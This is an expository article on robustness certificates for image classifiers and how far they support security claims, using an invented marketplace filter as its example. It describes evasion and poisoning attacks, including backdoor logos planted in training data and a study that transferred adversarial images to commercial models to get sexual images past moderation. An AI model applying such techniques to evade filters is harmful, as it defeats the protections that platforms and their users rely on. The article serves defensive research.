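# From Robustness Certificates for Single Inputs to Security Claims About Whole Systems

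## Certificates, attackers and security claims

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's prediction for one input stays the same under every change in a stated set. A security claim is a statement that attackers of a given kind will not cause a given harm at more than a given rate over a given period. Because a certificate covers only a mathematical function at one input, it can support a security claim about a deployed system only together with further premises, any of which may be false.

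Most of the models in question are classifiers, functions f that take an input x and return one of a fixed number of classes. For a photo, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The model computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Engineers fit the model's parameters to training data, a large collection of mostly labelled examples, instead of writing the scoring rules themselves. They then run the fitted model on unlabelled inputs.

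In an invented example, an online marketplace receives one million photo uploads a day from its sellers. It prohibits certain goods and uses an image filter to classify each photo as "accept" or "flag". Accepted photos go straight into public listings, while flagged ones wait for a human moderator. The company occasionally retrains the filter on past uploads. The attacker is a seller of prohibited goods, and harm occurs when the filter accepts a photo of those goods.

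### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it often looks the same as the original to a person. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that training produces a faulty model. Poisoning can degrade the model's performance overall or change its predictions for a few chosen inputs. It can also create a backdoor, in which the model learns to associate a small pattern with one class and assigns any input containing the pattern to that class.

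Our seller could try either evasion or poisoning. In an evasion attack, the seller retouches the photo of a forbidden item until the filter accepts it. The seller could poison the training data by, for example, uploading harmless photos with a small logo in the corner for months, hoping that the next retraining makes the filter more likely to accept any photo with that logo.

The standard evasion attack uses the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the model's error. The attacker takes a step in that direction, pulls the image back if it is too far from the original, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack). An attacker without that knowledge can use methods that rely only on submitting images and reading the model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods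 of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

Transfer works rather well in practice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran the gradient recipe against publicly available image models, then submitted the results to commercial systems whose parameters they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts, they tried either to make a system mistake one person for another or to get sexual images past moderation. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models, with techniques known for about a decade.

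### From tests to proofs

For years, researchers who wanted to defend a classifier usually changed its design or training, ran the known attacks against it and reported how often they failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine such defences from a single leading conference, all claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven appeared strong because their designs made the gradient missing, random or useless, so the gradient-following attacks used to test them failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

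One kind of defence, for instance, passed each photo through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Because cleaning barely changes the picture, Athalye and colleagues ignored the step when they computed the gradient but included it when they computed the prediction. With similar workarounds, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had placed on the attacker. Adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and add them with their correct labels, survived the study, keeping 47% accuracy under attack on one common set of small images.

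Even that survival is limited evidence. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. Tests against known attacks cannot show this. The wider record of defences is also poor. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small perturbations as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

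In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) looked for a way to end the arms race between attacks and defenses. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the damage that is possible. They instead computed an upper bound on the damage that any attack within a stated class could do. Their network, which read handwritten digits, was tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer. It misread 4.2% of unaltered test images, and the certificate showed that no attack that changes each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could raise the error above 35%.

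Some of the digits in the gap between 4.2% and 35% may be open to attack, and for others the bound may be too loose to prove that they are safe. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The certificate and its limits

Let B(x) be the perturbation set, meaning the set of changed versions of x that the certificate covers. A certificate for the input x then establishes that

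for every x′ in B(x), f(x′) = f(x).

A common choice for B(x) is a ball, the set of all images within some distance of x. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel or the ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixels. The certified radius is the size of the ball. Some procedures prove the formula with certainty, while others, such as randomized smoothing, use random sampling to establish it with a stated probability. With a confidence parameter of 0.001, the chance that a run issues a false certificate is at most one in a thousand. A failure to certify does not in general show that an adversarial example exists, since the method may have been too crude to find a proof.

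The formula holds for one input x. A certificate for a photo of a handbag does not cover a photo of the same handbag from another angle, because the balls in common use are small and the second photo lies far outside the first one's ball. Developers therefore certify many test inputs and report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. For the digit network, that share was at least 65%. Although each certificate is a proof, certified accuracy is a statistic about the test set, and extending it to other inputs requires statistical assumptions.

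The formula also covers only one B(x), and real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, such as fake login pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Cropping changes nearly every pixel value, so the result usually falls well outside a small ball, but a person still recognises the picture at once. Rando and colleagues therefore treat robustness inside a ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

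Finally, the formula checks whether two predictions agree, not whether either is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it certifiable at every point but useless. In the marketplace, a filter that accepted everything would receive a certificate of unlimited radius for each photo of prohibited goods.

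Many technical papers define certification in a way that excludes such cases. In Li and colleagues' definition, the procedure may certify x only if every point in the ball receives the true label. That is sensible for a test set, where the labels are known. A live upload has no known label, which is why the company needs a filter. The problem also arises with useful classifiers. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that alters an image so that a certified classifier both mislabels it and issues a strong certificate for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate is not enough to tell whether somebody has tampered with the input, though it is disputed whether certificates still improve security.

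### The parts of a security claim

A security claim has to specify an attacker, a harm, a rate, a period and a system boundary.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker's capabilities range from submitting queries to controlling training data or source code. The harm is an event that somebody cares about, which is not the same as a misclassification. If a filter flags a photo of a permitted handbag, it has made an error, but there has been no security failure. Harm can also occur when the filter is right, for example if a software fault publishes a photo that it correctly flagged. The boundary therefore matters because it determines which components and people the claim covers.

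The rate needs some care, because the attacker influences the number of attempts. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 disguised photos sounds strong, but if sellers upload 100,000 of them, 100 get through. For the marketplace a count of accepted photos over a fixed period is therefore more informative than a success rate per attempt. Its operator might like to claim the following (the figures are as invented as the company):

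> In any 30-day period, sellers who can upload photos and see whether the marketplace accepts them, but have no access to the company's computers, will get at most 300 photos of prohibited goods through the upload service and the filter into public listings.

At one million uploads a day, this allows ten accepted photos a day, or one per 100,000 uploads. Suppose the filter reached 99% certified accuracy in tests and live uploads behaved exactly like the test photos. One upload in a hundred, or 10,000 a day, would still be misclassified or lack a certificate. Most of these would show permitted goods that nobody wants to disguise. But the test figure does not show how many of the rest a seller could exploit, and the claim allows only ten a day.

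The certificate is stronger than the claim requires in one respect, because it covers every x′ in B(x) no matter how the attacker found it. Within that set, the operator needs no assumptions about the seller's skill or knowledge.

### From a certificate to a claim

Safety engineers support large claims with an assurance argument. It has the claim at the top, then the premises that together are supposed to make the claim true, then the evidence for each premise, such as a proof, a test result, a log or an audit. Engineers write this out so that others can challenge it piece by piece. A critic may find that a test used last year's photos (weak evidence), that sellers have changed their habits since then (a false premise), or that the premises could all be true and the claim still false (a gap in the argument).

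In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) built an argument of this kind for systems such as autonomous underwater vehicles, explicitly to connect robustness evidence about small regions of input to safety claims about a whole system. They combine this evidence with the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that the system meets in use, to estimate the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly drawn input. The structure carries over to security, but the random draw does not. A seller with a warehouse of forbidden goods may well study a classifier and send it the inputs it handles worst, whereas the inputs a vehicle meets at sea are not chosen to make its classifier fail.

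For the marketplace, a certificate can support the premise that no change inside B(x) turns "flag" into "accept" for one particular photo. To get from there to the operator's claim, the argument also needs these premises:

1. The perturbation set includes the changes that sellers actually make, and every image in it still deserves the same label as the original.
2. The photo at which the company computes the certificate is one that the filter classifies correctly, and not one that a seller has already manipulated.
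3. Sellers cannot get prohibited goods accepted with images that lie far from any natural photo.
4. The certified accuracy measured on test photos also holds for the photos that arrive in operation.
5. It continues to hold when sellers deliberately pick the photos with the weakest certificates.
6. The number of accepted photos stays within the limit even when sellers try again and again and learn from each answer.
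7. Nobody has altered more of the training data than the filter can tolerate.
8. The software in operation computes the same function that the proof describes, and the rest of the upload service acts on its output correctly.

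## How a certificate for a single input is computed

A certificate has to cover every image in the perturbation set, but there are too many to run the filter on each one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may stay the same or move by one brightness step in either direction, the set contains 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Certification methods therefore have to cover the whole set without checking each image. Most do this by analysing the arithmetic inside the network. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and draws a statistical conclusion from the outputs, without using the network's internal details.

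Methods that analyse the arithmetic work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. In the marketplace, let m(x) be the "flag" score minus the "accept" score, so the filter flags a photo when m(x) > 0. To certify a flagged photo, the company has to prove that m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x).

The true robust radius at x is the distance to the closest image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, describe an early kind of attack that searches for this image. A valid certified radius is at most the true radius and may be much smaller.

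### Exact verification

Networks compute their scores in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in a very common design, replaces a negative result by zero. This replacement, max(0, z), goes by the name ReLU. A toy filter for photos with two pixels, x1 and x2, might have two neurons, h1 and h2:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
m = h1 − h2

For the photo (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0.2 and the margin is 0.6, so the filter flags it. Suppose the seller may change each pixel by at most r. How large can r be before the filter accepts the photo?

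An exact method writes the network and the perturbation set as constraints and uses a solver to search the set for an x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0. Any such x′ is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is the certificate. The search is difficult because each ReLU has two modes, "off" for negative sums and "on" for positive ones. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the margin is a linear function of the input, and its minimum is easy to find.

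Take r = 0.25. The first pixel then lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and the second between 0.05 and 0.55. The sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.3, so h1 is always on. The difference x1 − x2 runs from −0.3 to 0.7, which leaves two cases for h2:

- With h2 off, m = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.3.
- With h2 on, m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.

Both minima are positive, so the photo has a certificate at 0.25. By the same reasoning, the true radius is 0.3. That is the change needed to darken the second pixel to zero, which is when the margin first reaches zero.

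One undecided neuron produced two cases, so a hundred could produce 2^100, or about 10^30. Solvers rule out many combinations without checking them, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (neuron outputs). Even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

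### Bound propagation

An approach that needs less computation finds, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take. The simplest version uses intervals. With r = 0.2, the first pixel lies in [0.3, 0.7] and the second in [0.1, 0.5], so h1 lies in [0.4, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.6]. The margin h1 − h2 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

Because the lower end is negative, the method issues no certificate, although the true minimum at this radius is 0.2. The intervals don't account for the fact that both neurons depend on the first pixel. The value 0.4 for h1 requires that pixel to be as dark as possible, and the value 0.6 for h2 requires it to be as bright as possible, so the two values cannot occur together.

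Linear bounds preserve that connection by expressing each neuron in terms of the pixels. The neuron h1 is always on, so it equals x1 + x2. For h2, the sum going into the ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15

Subtracting this from h1 gives

m ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.15

The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are as dark as allowed, at (0.3, 0.1), where it equals 0.1. That is above zero, so the photo has a certificate at radius 0.2. At radius 0.25 the minimum is −0.05, so this calculation no longer gives a certificate.

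The straight line is looser than the ReLU, and in a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer. Branch and bound removes it where necessary. It starts with linear bounds and, if they fail, picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem into the neuron's "on" and "off" cases, and bounds each case again. In the example at 0.25, a single split on h2 gives the two exact cases above and restores the certificate. In a large network, a tool may need anywhere from zero to thousands of splits.

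### Lipschitz margins

A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast a function can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the margin m(x) changes by at most L·d. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of m(x)/L. Once L is known for the whole network, certifying an input takes one run of the network and a division.

The usual way to find such a value is to multiply the limits of the layers. In the toy filter, moving each pixel by at most d changes each neuron's sum by at most 2d. The ReLU never enlarges a change, so the difference between the two neurons changes by at most 4d. This gives L = 4 and a certified radius of 0.6/4 = 0.15. The margin actually changes at a rate of at most 2, which would give the true radius of 0.3. The certified radius is smaller because multiplying the limits combines the worst cases of both layers, which cannot occur together.

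| Method | Certified radius in the toy example |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.15 |
| Product of layer limits | 0.15 |
| Linear bounds | 0.23 |
| Exact verification | 0.30 |

According to Cohen and colleagues, bounds on a global Lipschitz constant tend to be very loose for highly expressive networks. A bound that holds only near x would be tighter, but computing it exactly is intractable for general networks.

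Developers can train a network so that its bounds are tight, but this usually makes the network less accurate. Cohen and colleagues compared their method with networks that another group had trained for certification, in which many of the weights had become exactly zero.

### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either issues a certificate or finds a counterexample. Exact verification is both. Interval bounds, linear bounds and Lipschitz margins are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. For example, at radius 0.25 the linear bounds failed to certify a photo, even though no seller could have altered it within that radius to get it through the filter.

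In practice, even a complete method has a time limit and returns "unknown" when the limit expires. For the marketplace, "not certified" therefore covers photos that a seller could disguise, photos that are safe but hard to prove safe, and photos on which the computer ran out of time.

Even when a method is sound on paper, the software that implements it can contain errors. Since 2020 researchers have held an annual competition for verification tools, in which a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, in the regular track, the organisers counted five answers from the second-placed tool, two from another tool and 55 from SobolBox as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs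 by sampling, and its developer describes its certificates as unsound. In one set of test problems, every case has a hidden counterexample, so any certificate there probably indicates a bug. Some disagreements between tools are due to rounding errors.

### How far the tools have come

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools on 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and lists α,β-CROWN as the winner. It adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to make them as tight as possible and builds the branch-and-bound splits directly into the bounds. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also call an exact solver.

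Two researchers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT, from a French research institute, came third. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Both of the top two tools in 2026 fit that description.

The problems vary greatly in size. The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks, with average time limits calculated from the totals in Ladner and colleagues.

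| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers per input | Problems | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, small photos | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, small photos in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16, full-size photos | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

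Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has progressed since their developers first tried it, when the problems took from seconds to days and some runs never finished.

The largest entry needs more caution because some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow changes to all the pixels, while others allow a change to only one. The vision transformers have two or three layers and correctly classify only about 60% of unaltered test photos. In the transformer problems, the attacker may change each value by a single brightness step.

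The number of solved problems cannot serve as a certified accuracy. The 100-class benchmark excludes photos that plain linear bounds could already certify, and includes some with known adversarial examples to catch unsound tools. In the 2025 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, but 1,082 of those solutions were counterexamples.

### Randomized smoothing

The marketplace has to classify full-size photos, probably with a network of many millions of parameters. Randomized smoothing can certify predictions at that scale because it never analyses the parameters. It builds a new classifier instead. Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

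g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The procedure adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The certificate applies to g, so a company that certified g but screened its uploads with f would have no proof about the function it was using.

Engineers normally train f on noisy images as well. The noise is far larger than the changes the certificate covers, and a network trained only on clean photos may classify noisy ones badly.

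Smoothing helps because the clouds of noisy images around two nearby photos largely overlap. If f answers "flag" on nearly all of one cloud, it must also answer "flag" on a good part of the other. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a precise radius. Suppose that f returns the leading class with probability at least pA on noisy copies of x, and any other class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Then g gives the same prediction for every image at a Euclidean distance of less than

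R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If the only information about the other classes is that they share the remaining probability, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). The theorem holds for any f.

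#### The worst-case classifier

The proof for two classes considers the worst f that still satisfies the condition at x. Suppose the seller shifts the photo by δ, so the noise cloud is centred on x + δ. The region where f returns "accept" can be any set of images that contains at most 1 − pA of the original cloud. The worst f is the one whose "accept" region contains as much of the shifted cloud as possible.

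The best choice is the region whose images are much more likely under the shifted cloud than under the original one. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the ratio of these likelihoods grows steadily in the direction of δ. The region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the worst possible f is a linear classifier.

Because the original cloud has a share pA on the "flag" side, the boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The share of "flag" answers in the shifted cloud is then

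Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Any other f gives at least as many "flag" answers.

The same classifier shows that the bound is tight. It is consistent with the known probabilities pA and pB, and g changes its prediction as soon as the shift exceeds R, so pA and pB alone are not enough to certify a larger ball.

But a real network is not linear, so its true radius may well be larger. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how often f is right under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst cases and yields larger certified radii for the same smoothed classifier.

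#### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, uses n0 = 100 samples to choose a class, n = 100,000 samples to estimate its probability, and a confidence parameter alpha of 0.001:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
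3. From this count, compute a lower limit for pA that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses new samples because a class that won the first step by luck would have an inflated share if that share were measured on the same copies.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f flags 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a photo. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower limit is about 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is about 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Without the allowance for sampling error, the radius would be 1.16, so at this sample size the allowance reduces it only slightly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this size could move one value across its whole range or 1,000 values by about nine brightness steps each, out of 255.

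The certified radius is limited even when all the copies get the same answer. With 100,000 copies, the lower limit is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.9. With a million copies, the radius would rise to about 2.2, a gain of 14% for ten times the computation. Even for a filter that flagged every possible image, and so had an unlimited true radius, CERTIFY would still return 1.9 with 100,000 copies.

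Each run has a probability of at most alpha of producing a false certificate, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows as the company certifies more photos.

### Certified accuracies and their cost

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet photos, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test photos at several noise levels and gave the best result for each radius:

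| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

No single classifier achieves all four rows. More noise allows larger radii, but it also hides details that the base classifier needs, so accuracy on unaltered photos drops from 67% to 44%. The company would have to choose σ before deployment and accept the resulting accuracy.

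Even the 0.5 in the top row allows only a small change per pixel when an attacker spreads it over the whole photo. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if the seller changes all of them equally, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 lets each one move by about a third of one brightness step. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images would tolerate more noise and so permit larger radii. Three years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported that the radii were similar for small and large images, so the guaranteed change per pixel shrinks as resolution grows.

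Certifying one ImageNet photo took 110 seconds in 2019, and one 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 photo took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At 110 seconds each, certifying one million uploads a day would need more than 1,200 processors running around the clock. Prediction alone, with 100 noisy copies per photo and no radius, took 0.15 seconds.

A smaller radius also takes fewer runs of the network to certify. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certified ImageNet photos at a radius of 0.14 with 2,000 runs per photo, and reached a certified accuracy of 56.08%. At σ = 0.5, that radius requires only about 61% of the noisy copies to receive the same label, which a small sample can establish. The paper cites 35.0% for a 2023 verification method that needs only one run and no noise, though that method used a different network. The 56.08% is a poor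 measure of progress since 2019, because the radius is less than a third of the smallest one in the older table.

The paper also reports a certified ratio of 70.06%, which is the share of photos that received a certificate whether or not the prediction was right. So about 14% of all photos, or one in five of those certified, received a certificate for a wrong class. These were test photos that nobody had attacked.

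Two thousand runs per photo is still a lot for a busy service, so Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute that needs fewer. They compute full certificates on a set of sample photos and use them to tune a quick test, such as a threshold on the network's confidence. The quick test needs one run per photo, plus 50 to determine the class, and 56.11% of the photos passed it.

The guarantee is weaker, however. On average over future photos, the test will, at most 5% of the time, approve a photo whose prediction an attacker has changed. This limit is not guaranteed for any particular photo, class or subgroup, including photos of prohibited goods.

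## Choosing the set of changes and the radius to certify

To use a certificate in its security argument, the company has to assume that all images in the ball have the same true label, meaning the label competent human judges would give them, and that sellers stay inside the ball. Shrinking the radius makes the first assumption more likely to hold but leaves sellers more possible changes outside the ball. Enlarging the radius does the opposite.

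The company also has to choose how to measure distance, because a radius is meaningless without a distance measure. Researchers write ℓ∞ for the largest change to any single number in the image, ℓ2 for the Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 for the count of numbers that change.

### The smallest change that alters the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the point at which a radius becomes too large. Let O(x) be the true label of x. For a photo x with true label y,

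ε*(x) = the smallest size of a change Δ for which O(x + Δ) is a valid label other than y

An edit that makes a picture impossible for anyone to label, such as turning it into static, does not count, because the resulting image has no valid label. This suits the marketplace, since buyers could not recognise the goods in such a photo either.

The two-pixel filter from the previous section flagged the photo (0.5, 0.3), and exact verification certified that answer for changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Suppose human judges call a photo prohibited if its second pixel is brighter than 0.1, and permitted otherwise. Then ε*(x) is 0.2, because the second pixel has to darken by that much before the judges change their answer.

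A certificate at 0.25 is too wide because its ball contains the photo (0.5, 0.05), which the judges call permitted and the filter provably flags. This is an invariance adversarial example, a modified input whose true label has changed while the model's prediction has not. A certificate at 0.15 avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover (0.9, 0.3), which the judges still call prohibited and which a seller could produce by brightening one pixel. This filter happens to flag that photo too, but another filter with the same certificate might accept it.

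The harm an overly wide certificate does to the marketplace depends on the photo at the centre of the ball. If that photo shows prohibited goods and was flagged, the invariance examples around it show permitted goods, which a moderator can release. The invariance examples around an accepted photo of a handbag may show prohibited goods, and the certificate then proves that the filter lets them through. The company can therefore use larger radii for "flag" than for "accept". Randomized smoothing makes this difficult because it applies a single noise level to every photo before anyone knows its class.

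### Why no simple distance fits human labels

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. Each photo would then have a ball around it that contains all the harmless changes and no others. If the distance is misaligned, some photo x is at least as far from an image x1 with the same label as from an image x2 with a different label. Any ball around x that covers x1 also covers x2, so the company must either leave x1 uncovered or certify a wrong answer at x2.

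The usual distances are a poor measure of how much a photo's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photo with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They expect this in any collection that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes few pixels. In an earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry at a distance of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photo measured 24.3. A marketplace has many photos of small objects, such as a vial on a large kitchen table.

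Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance and one labelled image from each class, we can classify a new image by finding the labelled image nearest to it. By the definition of alignment, that image has the right label, so the distance alone solves the task. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

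The lemma concerns a distance that is right for every image. It doesn't rule out a small ball that contains only some of the harmless changes, which may be enough for many purposes. But the company cannot expect to write down the complete set of harmless changes before building the filter, because that set would already amount to a filter.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the same mismatch from the network's side. It compares all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class with the natural images that people would confidently assign to that class.

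### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether certified models certify wrong answers. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. For each test digit, their automated method searches the training images of other digits for the closest match. It can rotate, shift, shear or resize those images slightly, which rarely changes what digit they show. It then moves the test digit as far towards the match as the radius allows. The ℓ0 version copies over only the groups of pixels that seem necessary.

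They made 100 automated examples for each norm, with the ℓ∞ examples at radii of 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original.

| Examples | Share with a new label |
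|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, handmade | 88% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |

The successful ℓ0 examples changed an average of 26 pixels out of 784.

Another group had trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, it returned the original label 96% of the time, roughly in line with its certificates. But it agreed with the judges on only 63% of those examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The judges' labels had changed on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. Because the network hardly ever changed its answer, it was wrong about as often as the judges changed theirs, even though every certificate was still mathematically correct.

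Networks with no defence did better. On the automated examples at 0.4 that changed the judges' label, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the most robust models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against ℓ∞ changes of different sizes, and the networks matched the judges' labels less often as the training radius grew. Even training against changes below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these examples than having no defence.

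Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Their classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so this step removes most small changes and makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞. But the step also erases faint grey strokes, even one that would turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader.

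A company would probably not notice from its test results that it had chosen too large a radius. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so a feature can predict their labels well without defining them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which on MNIST is a fairly good sign of an 8. Small changes to each pixel don't alter that count much, so a network that relies on it can score well on both accuracy and certified accuracy. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to the judges, but those trained for large radii still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

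The margin also varies between digits. Jacobsen and colleagues found that crossing between some pairs of classes is easier than between others, and concluded that a single radius for all the data may be hard to set. In their ℓ∞ attack, for instance, they always tried to turn a 1 into a 7 or a 4, because those targets gave the most convincing results.

Results on MNIST are weak evidence for the marketplace, though. A change of 0.4 per pixel is 102 of 255 brightness steps, far more than anyone certifies on photos. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust at substantial radii, and they concede that it can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. The exact success rates are also uncertain. In the 2019 version, the rate for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 is 21% in a table, but according to the text, the judges agreed on a new label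 for only 14 of the 100 digits. The argument about misalignment carries over to photos, but the success rates have to come from elsewhere.

### Evidence from photographs

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos, the usual ℓ∞ radius is eight brightness steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under a standard set of attacks at that radius. They then checked whether people could still label the 2,629 attacked photos that had fooled it, and judged 727 invalid, meaning that the photo no longer clearly showed its original class.

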